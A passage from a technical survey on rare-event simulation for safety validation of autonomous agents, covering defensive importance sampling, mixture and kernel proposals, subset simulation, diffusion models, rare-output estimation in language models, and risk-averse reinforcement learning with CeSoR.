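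Pruning can remove a component that covers a real but uncommon failure. The strength $\beta$ starts at 1 in each round. If only two components remain and the ordinary EM update would leave their shares unchanged, the formula deletes the smaller one when its share is below about 22%. The left region in the running example has a 34% share, so its component would survive this step. With thresholds of 6 and −6.4, the region's share is 7%, and its component would be deleted.

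The covariance matrices also cause trouble. In the running example, an exact fit gives both components standard deviations of about 0.26, because the failures cluster just beyond the thresholds. The mixture then covers both regions, but its tails are so thin that the variance of the estimate is infinite. Fixing the components' variances at 1 avoids this problem, as does the defensive component described below.

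With several hazard variables, a fitted covariance matrix can also become singular, which means the component has zero width in some direction. Miller and colleagues keep the previous round's matrix when this happens. They also update only the means during the first half of the rounds, and found the high-dimensional problems very challenging without this schedule.

### The defensive component

Hesterberg's paper proposes a simple protection against a badly placed proposal. The engineer draws a share $\varepsilon$ of the runs from the base distribution and the rest from some other proposal $q_0$:

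$$q(x) = \varepsilon\,p(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,q_0(x).$$

The weight then has an upper limit everywhere,

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\varepsilon\,p(x) + (1-\varepsilon)\,q_0(x)} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

because the denominator is at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$. As a result, the variance of the estimate can be at most about $1/\varepsilon$ times that of plain Monte Carlo, however bad $q_0$ is. He and Owen give the exact bound for the estimator used here as

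$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\Big[\ell(1-\ell) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell^2\Big],$$

and the second term is negligible for rare failures.

The defensive component needs no information about where the failures are. Hesterberg generally uses a share $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems. He also recommends drawing exactly $\varepsilon N$ runs from the base distribution instead of leaving the number to chance.

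Suppose an engineer in the running example knows only about the right region and uses $N(3,1)$ for $q_0$. The table shows the results for different defensive shares, calculated from the normal distribution.

| Share from the base distribution | Left-hand failures per 10,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one | True variance compared with plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000003 | 10.6 billion | 1.7 million times larger |
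| 10% | 0.69 | 43,600 | 3.4 times larger |
| 50% | 3.4 | 8,700 | 1.5 times smaller |
| 100% (plain Monte Carlo) | 6.9 | 4,360 | The same |

Drawing even 10% of the runs from the base distribution prevents the worst errors. A left-hand failure in a batch of 10,000 runs then has a weight of about 10 and adds 0.001 to the estimate, instead of raising it above 100. If the engineer knows about both regions, drawing this share from the base distribution reduces the improvement over plain Monte Carlo only from 125-fold to 110-fold. The variance of the thin-tailed mixture, which was infinite, becomes about 70 times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's.

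However, finding an unanticipated failure takes more runs than with plain Monte Carlo. If $q_0$ practically never reaches a region of base probability $r$, each draw from the mixture lands there with probability $\varepsilon r$. As in the earlier calculation for traffic categories, a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about $3/(\varepsilon r)$ runs. If the failure has a base probability of one in a million and 10% of draws come from the base distribution, this is 30 million runs, ten times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs. The same limit applies to CeSoR, a method for training risk-averse agents. It also draws a share of its episodes from the base distribution, and those episodes contain unanticipated hazards only at their natural rate.

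A wrong estimate can also look accurate. In the example with a 10% share, half of all batches of 10,000 runs contain no left-hand failure. These batches give estimates near 0.00135, with an apparent relative error of about 2%. Hesterberg suggests checking that the average weight is close to 1, that a few runs don't dominate the estimated error, and that the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative) is reasonably large. Batches without a left-hand failure would normally pass all three checks.

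Choosing the defensive share from trial data is risky for the same reason. Hesterberg mentions this option, and He and Owen optimise all the shares of a mixture from a preliminary sample. But if that sample contains only right-hand failures, the base distribution appears to waste runs, so its estimated best share is zero. The engineer should therefore set a minimum share in advance.

### How much the known regions are worth

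Hesterberg's case study compares a quick defensive design with one based on detailed knowledge. A power company had to decide how much oil to store before winter. It burned oil only when its other sources fell short, and a shortage had a probability of about 0.003. The simplified model covers three months, and surplus energy from one month cannot be used in another.

The quick design drew half of its runs from the base distribution and half from a single tilt towards high demand and low supply. The detailed design replaced the single tilt with seven, one for every combination of months that could exhaust the stock, such as December alone or December with January. Each tilt targeted the edge of its own part of the failure set.

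| Design | Efficiency for shortage probability | Efficiency for expected shortage cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1 | 1 |
| Base distribution and one tilt | 12 | 26 |
| Base distribution and seven tilts | 55 | 212 |

Efficiency here is the factor by which the variance falls for the same number of runs. The seven tilts were several times more efficient than one, but someone first had to work out the seven routes to a shortage. This was easy in this model because three months have only seven non-empty combinations. The quick design still worked well with a single tilt, even though that tilt fitted the failure set poorly.

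A defensive mixture can still be much worse than its best component. Suppose that $q_0$ happens to be the ideal proposal, which gives the answer without error. Mixing in 10% from the base distribution raises the relative error of a single draw from zero to 33%. Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, correct for this with control variates, quantities with a known average that can be used to cancel out some of the noise. The corrected estimate for a mixture of $q_1,\dots,q_J$ is

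$$\hat\ell_\beta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbb{1}_F(x_i)\,p(x_i)-\sum_j\beta_j\,q_j(x_i)}{q(x_i)} + \sum_j\beta_j.$$

The added terms cancel on average because every density integrates to one. The engineer chooses the coefficients $\beta_j$ by regression. By a theorem of He and Owen, the variance with the best coefficients is no greater than if the engineer had sampled from the best component alone, using only the runs assigned to it. In the ideal case above, the error is again zero.

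This guarantee compares the mixture with the components on the engineer's list. If the list contains only the base distribution and $N(3,1)$, the base distribution is the better of the two for the whole problem, so the guarantee is no stronger than the defensive bound. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applies the correction to vehicle testing and points out that the coefficients are hard to estimate when scenarios have many variables.

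### Low-rank mixtures for many hazard variables

The number of variables also limits the mixture. The F-16 simulation has 202 hazard variables, so a full covariance matrix contains 20,503 separate numbers for each component. Kruse and colleagues used 10,000 runs per round in their search and kept the worst 20%. With eight components, this leaves an average of 250 runs to estimate each matrix.

Kruse and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by assuming that each component varies mainly in a few directions:

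$$x = Wz + \mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \Sigma = WW^{\top} + \sigma^2 I.$$

Here $z$ is a short list of standard normal variables, eight in the experiments, and $W$ is a matrix that converts them into hazard variables. The component can stretch in the eight directions given by $W$ and has the same width $\sigma$ in all the others. Each component has about 1,600 parameters, which EM can still fit with explicit formulas.

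They tested these low-rank mixtures on three systems. The first, Branches, is an artificial problem with four failure regions, each 3.5 standard deviations from the origin. The second is an oscillator that fails if its displacement after two seconds is above 0.1 or below −0.06, and the third is the F-16, which can stall or hit the ground. The table gives the results for the cross-entropy method, averaged over 50 trials. Coverage is the share of reference failures from ordinary simulation that have at least one generated sample nearby.

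| Problem | Low-rank: error | Low-rank: coverage | Full covariance: error | Full covariance: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches, 40 variables | −2.4% | 0.94 | −99.7% | 0.69 |
| Branches, 60 variables | +0.1% | 0.94 | −99.9% | 0.59 |
| Oscillator, 100 variables | −1.2% | 0.95 | −99.9% | 0.92 |
| Oscillator, 200 variables | +0.4% | 0.95 | −99.9% | 0.95 |
| F-16, 202 variables | −49% | 0.52 | −99.9% | 0.65 |

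On Branches and the oscillator, the low-rank mixture gives an accurate estimate, while the full-covariance mixture gives one that is almost zero. Both had eight components, so the full-covariance mixture did not fail for lack of them.

The F-16 results are much weaker. The low-rank estimates were about half the true probability on average, with a standard deviation of 62 percentage points between trials. Each estimate used about 69,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would produce about 42 failures in that many runs, which gives a relative error of about 15% and no bias, so it would have been better for estimating this failure probability.

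The low-rank mixtures found both of the F-16's failure modes, stalls and ground collisions, whereas the full-covariance mixtures found only stalls. Yet the full-covariance mixtures had higher coverage. In a variant of the experiment that moves the samples by Markov chain, their coverage reached 0.89, compared with 0.60 for the low-rank mixtures. Kruse and colleagues noticed that the ground collisions were missing when they looked at plots of the flights. They had measured coverage on the 202 hazard variables rather than on what happened to the aircraft, and similar sequences of sensor errors may end in different kinds of failure.

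The experiments are also a fairly easy test of discovering failure regions. Kruse and colleagues allowed eight components for two to four known regions, so there were always enough. The failure probabilities were between 0.0006 and 0.001, so a first batch of 10,000 draws from the base distribution contained six to ten failures on average. An unanticipated mode with a probability of one in a million would probably be absent from that batch, and a search for it would depend entirely on near misses.

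### Searching a model for every dominating point

If failure is defined by the output of a neural network or a set of decision trees, an engineer can sometimes search the model itself instead of waiting for samples. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, estimate how often such a model's output exceeds a threshold when its inputs are normally distributed. Their algorithm lists the dominating points, the points at which an efficient mixture needs a tilt:

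1. Find the failure with the highest base density.
2. Draw the flat boundary through this point, as in the definition of dominating points, and exclude everything beyond it.
3. Repeat the search among the remaining inputs until the solver proves that they contain no failures.

In the running example, the search would return 3, exclude everything above it, return −3.2, exclude everything below that, and stop. The engineer would then build a mixture with one tilt per point. Unlike the methods that rely on samples, this search ends with a proof that the list of points is complete.

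The proof is possible because the models are piecewise linear. A rectified linear unit, the usual building block of such networks, leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. One yes-or-no variable per unit can record which case applies, and once all these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function. A decision tree also consists of yes-or-no splits. Each search can therefore be written as a mixed integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables.

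The solver needs every weight of the network or every split of the trees, and a base distribution that is normal or a mixture of normals. If a crash also depends on the car's physics and on other drivers, the program would have to include them as well as the agent's network. Bai and colleagues treat the output of a single model as a first step towards evaluating whole systems. Computing time also limits the method. In the digit-recognition test described earlier, Bai and colleagues could not complete the list.

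For a black-box simulator, one can train a network to imitate it and search the network instead. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) first collect runs with any general method, such as cross-entropy, and train a classifier to separate failures from safe runs. They then list the dominating points of the set that the classifier labels as failures. Because the classifier may be wrong, they estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. A poor classifier makes the bound too high but, under their assumptions, never too low.

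The main assumption is orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a hazard setting causes a failure, increasing any of its variables also causes one. It follows that if a run is safe, all settings with lower values are safe too, so the classifier can rule them out without missing a failure. The assumption is plausible for hazards that only get worse in one direction, such as the strength of a headwind.

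The running example violates the assumption, because an error of −3.2 causes a crash and an error of 0 does not. Suppose the first stage includes a safe run at 2.9. The method would then classify every error below 2.9 as safe and give an upper bound of 0.00187, the probability of an error above 2.9. The true failure probability is 0.00204, which is above the supposed upper bound. A left-hand failure in the first stage would show that the assumption is false, but a search that has already moved to the right is very unlikely to produce one.

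## Nonparametric and learned generative proposals

A mixture of normal distributions has a limited number of components, each with a fixed shape. Nonparametric methods remove this limit by building the proposal from the samples. Normalizing flows and diffusion models are very flexible but still parametric, since each has a fixed list of parameters, often many thousands, although De Gelder and colleagues also call flows non-parametric. Both approaches can represent failure sets that no simple family fits but, like cross-entropy, they learn only from the samples already drawn.

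### Kernel proposals

De Gelder and colleagues built a nonparametric proposal for the cut-in scenarios described earlier. They simulated 10,000 scenarios from the base distribution, kept the $n$ most critical ones and placed a small normal distribution, called a kernel, on each:

$$q(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} N(x;\,x_i,\,h^2 I).$$

They then drew another 10,000 scenarios from $q$ and weighted the results by $p/q$. They chose the kernel width, or bandwidth, $h$ by leaving out one data point at a time and finding the width that made the omitted points most probable. They used kernels for the proposal even when a flow supplied the base distribution, because kernels tend to put too much probability in the tails. The extra width requires more runs, but a proposal that is too narrow can miss crashes.

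In the running example, suppose the engineer draws 10,000 runs from the base distribution and keeps the 100 closest to either failure region. About 64 of these lie on the right and 36 on the left. With a bandwidth of 0.3, the kernel proposal covers both sides, and about 30% of its draws are failures (figures calculated from the normal distribution). The engineer did not have to specify the number of regions. But the tails of such narrow kernels are too thin, so the estimate has infinite variance for any bandwidth below 0.71 unless the engineer adds a defensive component.

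If the score measured only the gap in front, however, all 100 runs would lie on the right, and the proposal would almost never sample the left region.

Kernel estimates also work poorly with many hazard variables. For a smooth density in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared error of the best kernel estimate shrinks like $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Halving this error therefore requires $2^{(d+4)/4}$ times as many samples.

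| Problem | Hazard variables | Increase in samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 2.4 times |
| Cut-ins | 4 | 4 times |
| Sensor errors at an intersection (below) | 92 | 17 million times |
| F-16 dive | 202 | $3 \times 10^{15}$ times |

De Gelder and colleagues accordingly suggest that flows may be better for scenarios with more variables.

### Subset simulation

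Subset simulation avoids estimating a density. It writes the small failure probability as a product of larger ones:

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}), \qquad F_1 \supset F_2 \supset \cdots \supset F_m = F.$$

Each $F_k$ contains the hazards whose score passes a threshold, and the thresholds get closer to failure from round to round. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, used 500 samples per round and kept a tenth of them. With these settings, the method works as follows:

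1. Draw 500 hazards from the base distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep the 50 closest to failure. The least critical of them sets the threshold.
3. Start a Markov chain from each survivor and extend it to ten samples. Each step proposes a small change to the hazard and rejects it if the result falls short of the threshold. The accepted steps follow the base distribution restricted to hazards beyond the threshold.
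4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the samples are failures.
5. Multiply the estimated probability by 0.1 for each threshold passed, then by the fraction of failures in the last round.

With a score that measures the distance to the nearer region, the running example needs two thresholds. The first keeps values above 1.55 or below −1.75, and the second keeps values above 2.49 or below −2.69. About a fifth of the last samples are failures, so the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.204 = 0.00204$. This takes 1,400 runs, because each round reuses the 50 survivors. The relative error would be about 21% if the chain samples were independent, and is somewhat higher in practice. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs has a relative error of 59%. Both sides remain well represented, with about 20 of the first 50 survivors on the left.

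The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as failures become rarer, so a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about nine rounds and 4,100 runs. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), an introduction to the method, reports that subset simulation drastically outperforms plain Monte Carlo when all the failures lie beyond one flat boundary.

Two related methods also replace unpromising samples with copies of promising ones. Multilevel splitting suits hazards that unfold over time. Whenever a simulation crosses a threshold, the program copies it and continues each copy with fresh randomness. Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of weighted samples through a series of distributions that approach the failures, occasionally resampling them in proportion to their weights. A region represented by a single sample of average weight has a 37% chance of disappearing at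 each simple random resampling.

### How a region dies out

None of these methods records where earlier samples were. If no survivor lies in or near a region, the next round has nothing there to copy, and only a long jump can reach the region again. At the second threshold in the running example, a chain with normal steps of standard deviation 1 would cross from the right to the left at most about once in nine million steps.

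Breitung constructed examples in which this happens even though the lost region is the most important one. In one of them, the agent fails if $u_1 \ge 4$ or $u_2 \ge 5$, where both variables are standard normal. The failure at 4 accounts for 99% of the failure probability. The score is the smaller of two safety margins:

$$g_1 = \begin{cases} 0.85 - 0.1u_1 & u_1 \le 3.5\\ 4 - u_1 & u_1 > 3.5\end{cases} \qquad g_2 = \begin{cases} 2.3 - u_2 & u_2 \le 2\\ 0.5 - 0.1u_2 & u_2 > 2.\end{cases}$$

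The margin for $u_1$ shrinks slowly until just before failure, while the margin for $u_2$ shrinks quickly at first and slowly later. The table, calculated from Breitung's formulas, shows how this affects the survivors if every round keeps exactly a tenth of the probability.

| Probability beyond the threshold | Share on the $u_1$ side | Expected survivors there, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 24 |
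| 1% | 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 51% | 26 |
| Actual failures | 99% | – |

In most runs, nothing on the $u_1$ side survives the second round. The estimate then approaches $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, about 110 times too low. The remaining chains still vary $u_1$, so they can return to the lost side, but the probability of this is only a few per cent per round.

Breitung also gives an example in which only the score changes and the failure boundary stays the same, and reports that the estimate falls by the same factor of 110. The formula as printed does not seem to produce this result, because it ranks almost all the samples by the variable that leads to the likelier failure. It would produce the result if the altered part of the score were about 100 times larger. In the running example, if the score measured only the gap in front, subset simulation would discard every left-hand sample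 in the first round, and the later thresholds would prevent new samples from returning to that side.

A failure region can also disappear from the sample by chance, even when the score favors no region. Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on a problem with four equally likely regions, where the agent fails if $|u_1u_2|$ exceeds a limit. All four regions appeared in only nine runs. Three appeared in 29 runs, two in 11 and one in a single run. The estimated failure probability can still be right, because by symmetry the same fraction of samples passes each threshold in every region, though Breitung expects the estimate to be too low. Even with an accurate estimate, a sample that leaves out a quarter or more of the failures is of little help for training an agent on them.

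One remedy is to let the search return to regions it neglected earlier. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tests a method on a piecewise linear function that Breitung designed to make subset simulation fail. The method approximates the score separately in different parts of the hazard space and chooses which part to refine next. Most runs underestimated the failure probability at first, but later returned to the neglected part and corrected the estimate. The median run needed 400 evaluations of the score. This problem had only two variables, and dividing up the space is much harder with hundreds.

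### Flows and diffusion models

A normalizing flow draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution and passes it through an invertible neural network, $x = f(z)$. The density of the result is

$$q(x) = N\big(f^{-1}(x);\,0,\,I\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the determinant accounts for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around $x$. The engineer can therefore calculate the importance weights exactly.

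Because the network is continuous, a single flow cannot split a normal distribution into two separate pieces. In the running example, the ideal proposal requires a jump from −3.2 to 3 at $z = -0.42$. A flow has to rise steeply between these values instead, and some of its draws land on harmless values in between. Reducing these to 1% of the draws requires an average slope of about 230 across the gap. Functions this steep can be hard to train, which is one reason to combine a flow with a mixture.

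A diffusion model works differently. Starting from a data point $x_0$, such as a sequence of sensor errors, a fixed procedure adds a little noise at each of $K$ steps:

$$x_k \sim N\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,x_{k-1},\;\beta_k I\big).$$

A diffusion model adds noise to data in steps until almost nothing but noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse the steps, so it can start from pure noise and produce new data. Unlike a flow, a diffusion model has no simple formula for its density, so importance weights are difficult to calculate. It is better suited to generating failures than to estimating how often they occur.

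### Sensor errors at an intersection

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a diffusion model to cause a simulated car to crash at a four-way intersection. The car enters from the south and meets one other vehicle, which may come from any of the four roads. At each of 23 time steps, the car measures the other vehicle's relative position and velocity with some error and adjusts its acceleration. The hazard variables are the four measurement errors at each step, 92 numbers in all. The score is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run.

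They trained a separate model for each direction from which the other vehicle could come:

1. Draw starting positions, speeds and sensor errors from the base distribution, simulate the runs and train the model on all of them. The model receives the starting situation and a target distance as inputs.
2. Set a cutoff at the distance that a tenth of the latest runs fell below.
3. Ask the model for sensor errors that would bring the vehicles closer than the cutoff, and simulate them.
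4. Add the results to the stored runs, recalculate the cutoff, and train the model on all the stored runs below it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cutoff reaches zero or stops changing.

The reference failures came from up to 707.2 million plain simulations per scenario, run on a computer cluster over three weeks. The model was compared with a cross-entropy search that used a single normal distribution. Coverage here compares the vehicles' paths, not the sensor errors.

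| Other vehicle from | Plain runs | Plain failure rate | Diffusion: failure rate | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: failure rate | Cross-entropy: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2.5 million | $7.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.5% | 0.90 | 1.3% | 0.48 |
| West | 50 million | $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.9% | 0.43 | 0.7% | 0.24 |
| East | 11 million | $9.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.6% | 0.78 | 1.4% | 0.38 |
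| South | 707.2 million | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21% | 0.80 | 0 | – |

In the north, west and east scenarios, the diffusion model covered almost twice as many of the reference failures as cross-entropy did. Cross-entropy produced more failures per run in the north, but they were concentrated in fewer kinds. It found no failures in the south scenario. According to Wang and colleagues, the failures there are widely scattered, and a single normal distribution represents them poorly.

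The south result also shows how much a good score can help. The diffusion model needed about five rounds in that case. If each round used the stated batch of 256 simulations, the model trained on about 1,500 runs. Only about one in 450 sets of that many plain runs would contain a crash, so the search must have relied almost entirely on near misses. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the rarest failures gave by far the highest failure rate.

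The comparison does not establish that diffusion models are better than mixtures. The baseline had only one component, and its description includes no way to adapt to the starting situation, which the diffusion model received as an input. Training the diffusion model on one older graphics card took 16 hours for the south scenario, 31 for the west, 33 for the east and 90 for the north, compared with roughly 32 hours per scenario for cross-entropy. Even the diffusion model left more than half of the reference failures in the west scenario uncovered.

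The training also uses no importance weights to correct for how often the model has already generated each kind of failure, so a kind that appears early can become more common in later rounds. Because of this, the training doesn't guarantee a match with the reference failures, although the experiments found one.

Wang and colleagues chose the distance score, divided the task into four scenarios and decided what to vary, although they say that the method needs no prior knowledge of the driving system. Both methods alter only the sensor errors and leave the other driver's behaviour to the simulator's ordinary random draws. Neither method therefore makes it easier to find a crash that requires unusual driving by the other vehicle.

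The base distribution is also unrealistic. Wang and colleagues raised the noise to obtain a reasonable failure rate, and the stated variance implies a standard deviation of about 2.6, in units where a lane is 0.04 wide. If the sensor readings use the same units, the car can hardly detect the other vehicle.

### Making mixture components repel each other

FAMIS, a method that Helal and Elvira presented in September 2026, combines a flow with a mixture. Several normal distributions pass through the same flow, which transforms them into more complicated shapes. Because the components start out separate, the flow doesn't have to split one distribution to cover two regions.

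Training uses a smoothed version of failure, as in improved cross-entropy, and gradually sharpens it. It also rewards the components for being different from the mixture as a whole:

$$\text{loss} = \text{fit} - \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{JSD}(q_n, q), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(q_n,q) = \tfrac12 D(q_n,m_n) + \tfrac12 D(q,m_n),$$

where $m_n$ is the average of $q_n$ and $q$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Helal and Elvira set $\lambda$ to 2. With two equal components, the total reward is 0 if they are identical and 0.86 if they do not overlap.

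This repulsion keeps components from collapsing onto each other, but it contains no information about where other failures are. In the running example, one component could cover values from 3 to 3.2 and the other values above 3.2. They would receive almost the full reward without covering any left-hand failures.

The method relies mainly on the defensive density, a Cauchy distribution with very heavy tails, to find new regions. Helal and Elvira recommend drawing 30% to 50% of the training samples from it at first and 5% to 15% at the end. With a scale of 1, about 10% of Cauchy draws in the running example land in each failure region, so a first batch of 100 samples would contain three to five left-hand failures from the Cauchy draws.

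As with the heavy-tailed start to cross-entropy, this helps much less when there are many variables. With 100 variables, the probability that all of them fall within four standard deviations is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for a Cauchy draw, compared with 99% for a draw from the base distribution. Helal and Elvira also leave the Cauchy draws out of the final estimate, so these draws help to find regions during training but do not cap the weights in that estimate.

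The tests cover five groups of artificial problems. The most informative one here has four separate regions where $|x_1x_2| \ge 10$. The table gives the typical relative error of the estimate over 100 runs.

| Samples per training round | Two components | Four components |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 49% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 42% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 1.4% |

An estimate that included only two of the four equal regions would be 50% too low, which is close to the error with two components. Using 20 times as many samples helped much less than adding two components.

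FAMIS also did well with many variables. On a problem with 100 to 300 variables and failure probabilities near $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$, its average logarithmic error was between 0.06 and 0.12, compared with about 0.20 for subset simulation. On another problem, with 51 variables, REIN, an earlier flow method, gave estimates that averaged less than a quarter of the true value, while FAMIS was within 1% on average. But only the two-dimensional tests had clearly separated failure regions, so the results do not show whether FAMIS can find several regions among hundreds of variables, as a driving simulator might require.

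FAMIS needs no known failures to start, but the engineer still chooses the number of components, so Helal and Elvira's claim that it needs no prior knowledge of the failure modes is too strong. They say this choice is straightforward when the number of modes is known. In the four-region test, a wrong choice caused an error of about 50%.

The method also depends on the score and its scale. Training starts by treating runs within about five units of failure as partial failures. In the running example, this includes every run, because no value between the two regions is more than 3.1 from failure. If the engineer measured the same distance in thousandths of a unit, almost no runs would count as partial failures. Helal and Elvira tuned all the methods for each example, which is harder when the right answer is unknown.

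### Rare outputs of language models

The same choice between a simple family and a more flexible sampler arises for language models, where the hazard is an input text. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random text would make a small model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used about 4.3 billion samples per model and type of text to measure the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls.

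Their factorised proposal treats each position in the text separately. It multiplies the base probability of token $x_i$ at position $i$ by $e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$, where $s_i$ is the token's average linear effect on the target's score and $T$ controls the strength. This is exponential tilting, applied to each position. The alternative tilts by the target's score for the whole text, $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

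This distribution can take account of combinations of tokens, but drawing from it requires a Markov chain that changes one token at a time.

Suppose the target appears only when the last two tokens match, and there are 100 equally likely tokens. A factorised proposal can make matching pairs common only by favouring a few tokens. If it uses ten of the 100 equally, 10% of the pairs match, but it never produces the other 90 matching pairs. If it uses all 100 equally, it covers every matching pair but is no better than plain sampling. The whole-text proposal can favour all 100 matching pairs, although the chain still has to reach them.

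Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat\ell$ with the loss $\ell/\hat\ell - \ln(\ell/\hat\ell) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table shows the average loss over eight types of text, after a correction fitted to each method.

| Model | Factorised | Markov chain | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.37 | 1.55 | 2.49 |
| 2 layers | 1.70 | 1.65 | 2.59 |
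| 4 layers | 1.92 | 1.48 | 2.62 |

The factorised proposal did better on the smallest model, and the Markov chain did better on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models having more complex interactions between tokens. Three tiny models are weak evidence for a trend, and the results varied widely with the text. On the four-layer model, the Markov chain did much better than the factorised proposal on a fill-in-the-pattern prompt (0.55 against 2.30) but worse on Spanish text (2.19 against 1.66).

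Both methods have to find at least one input that produces the rare output, and Wu and Hilton expect them to fail when such inputs are hard to find. They therefore also tried to estimate the probability without finding one. One of these estimators splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them. This turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. The estimator was less accurate than either proposal method, and more samples did not close the gap, because the independence assumption was wrong. It also gives no example of a dangerous input to train on, although Wu and Hilton suggest training the model to lower the estimated probability directly.

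*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses Wu and Hilton's activation method as a baseline for its own splitting method, GA-AMLS. GA-AMLS estimates the probability of the rare-event region. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) considers models whose internals the tester cannot inspect.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the input fixed and estimate how often repeated sampling gives a harmful answer. Their proposal is an unsafe version of the same model, made by altering its activations. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But as with the altered models of Yang and colleagues, the alteration may make some kinds of harmful answer rarer.

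## What an agent trained on the sampled hazards learns

The earlier sections mainly covered how well a proposal estimates a failure probability. In training, each simulated episode also changes how the agent behaves. If the proposal rarely samples the hazards that cause a failure, the agent gets little practice in avoiding it, and what the agent learns from other hazards may make that failure more likely.

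### Learning from the worst episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The usual goal is to maximise the average return, which is the total reward of an episode. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes barely changes this average unless it is extremely costly. Risk-averse methods therefore often maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

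$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = E[R \mid R \le q_\alpha],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes fall below.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, showed how to estimate the gradient of this quantity from $N$ simulated episodes. Including importance weights $w_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[R_i \le \hat q_\alpha]\,(R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

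Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, not the strength of a tilt, and $\log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the log probability of the actions in episode $i$. If the engineer doesn't subtract $\hat q_\alpha$, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how many episodes they run.

This method, called GCVaR, learns only from the worst $\alpha N$ of $N$ episodes, which is four episodes when $\alpha = 1\%$ and $N = 400$. Tamar and colleagues therefore recommend importance sampling when $\alpha$ is small, so that more of the simulated episodes are bad.

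Discarding the better episodes can also keep the agent from learning the solution. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze. The short path to the target crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and meeting the guard loses the agent 32 points on average. The long path takes a few more steps but avoids the guard. During GCVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned that the long path was good. It ended up avoiding both the guard and the target, for a constant return of −32.

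When all the worst episodes have the same return, $R_i - \hat q_\alpha$ is zero for each of them, so learning stops. Greenberg and colleagues proved that a policy is very unlikely to escape this state if much more than $\alpha$ of the episodes have that return. If 25% of them do, with $\alpha = 5\%$ and 400 episodes per batch, the probability of escaping within a million training steps is below $10^{-7}$.

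### How CeSoR works

Their method, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk optimisation), makes the conditions harder while initially letting the agent learn from good episodes too. In the standard setting, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw the hazard variables for 400 episodes, 80 from the base distribution and 320 from the current proposal.
2. Simulate the episodes. Those from the base distribution get a weight of 1. Those from the proposal get the importance weight $p/q$, but any weight below 1/5 or above 5 is set to that limit.
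3. Use the 80 base episodes to estimate the return that marks the worst fraction $\alpha$.
4. Refit the proposal by cross-entropy to the worst 20% of the episodes, or to all those below the mark from step 3 if there are more of them.
5. Update the policy using the worst fraction $\alpha'$ of outcomes. This fraction starts at 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and falls steadily to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training.

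The proposal has to keep changing because the agent changes as it trains. A hazard that defeats an untrained agent may be harmless to a trained one, and different conditions may become the worst. The 80 base episodes let the search detect this shift, at least for hazards common enough to appear among them.

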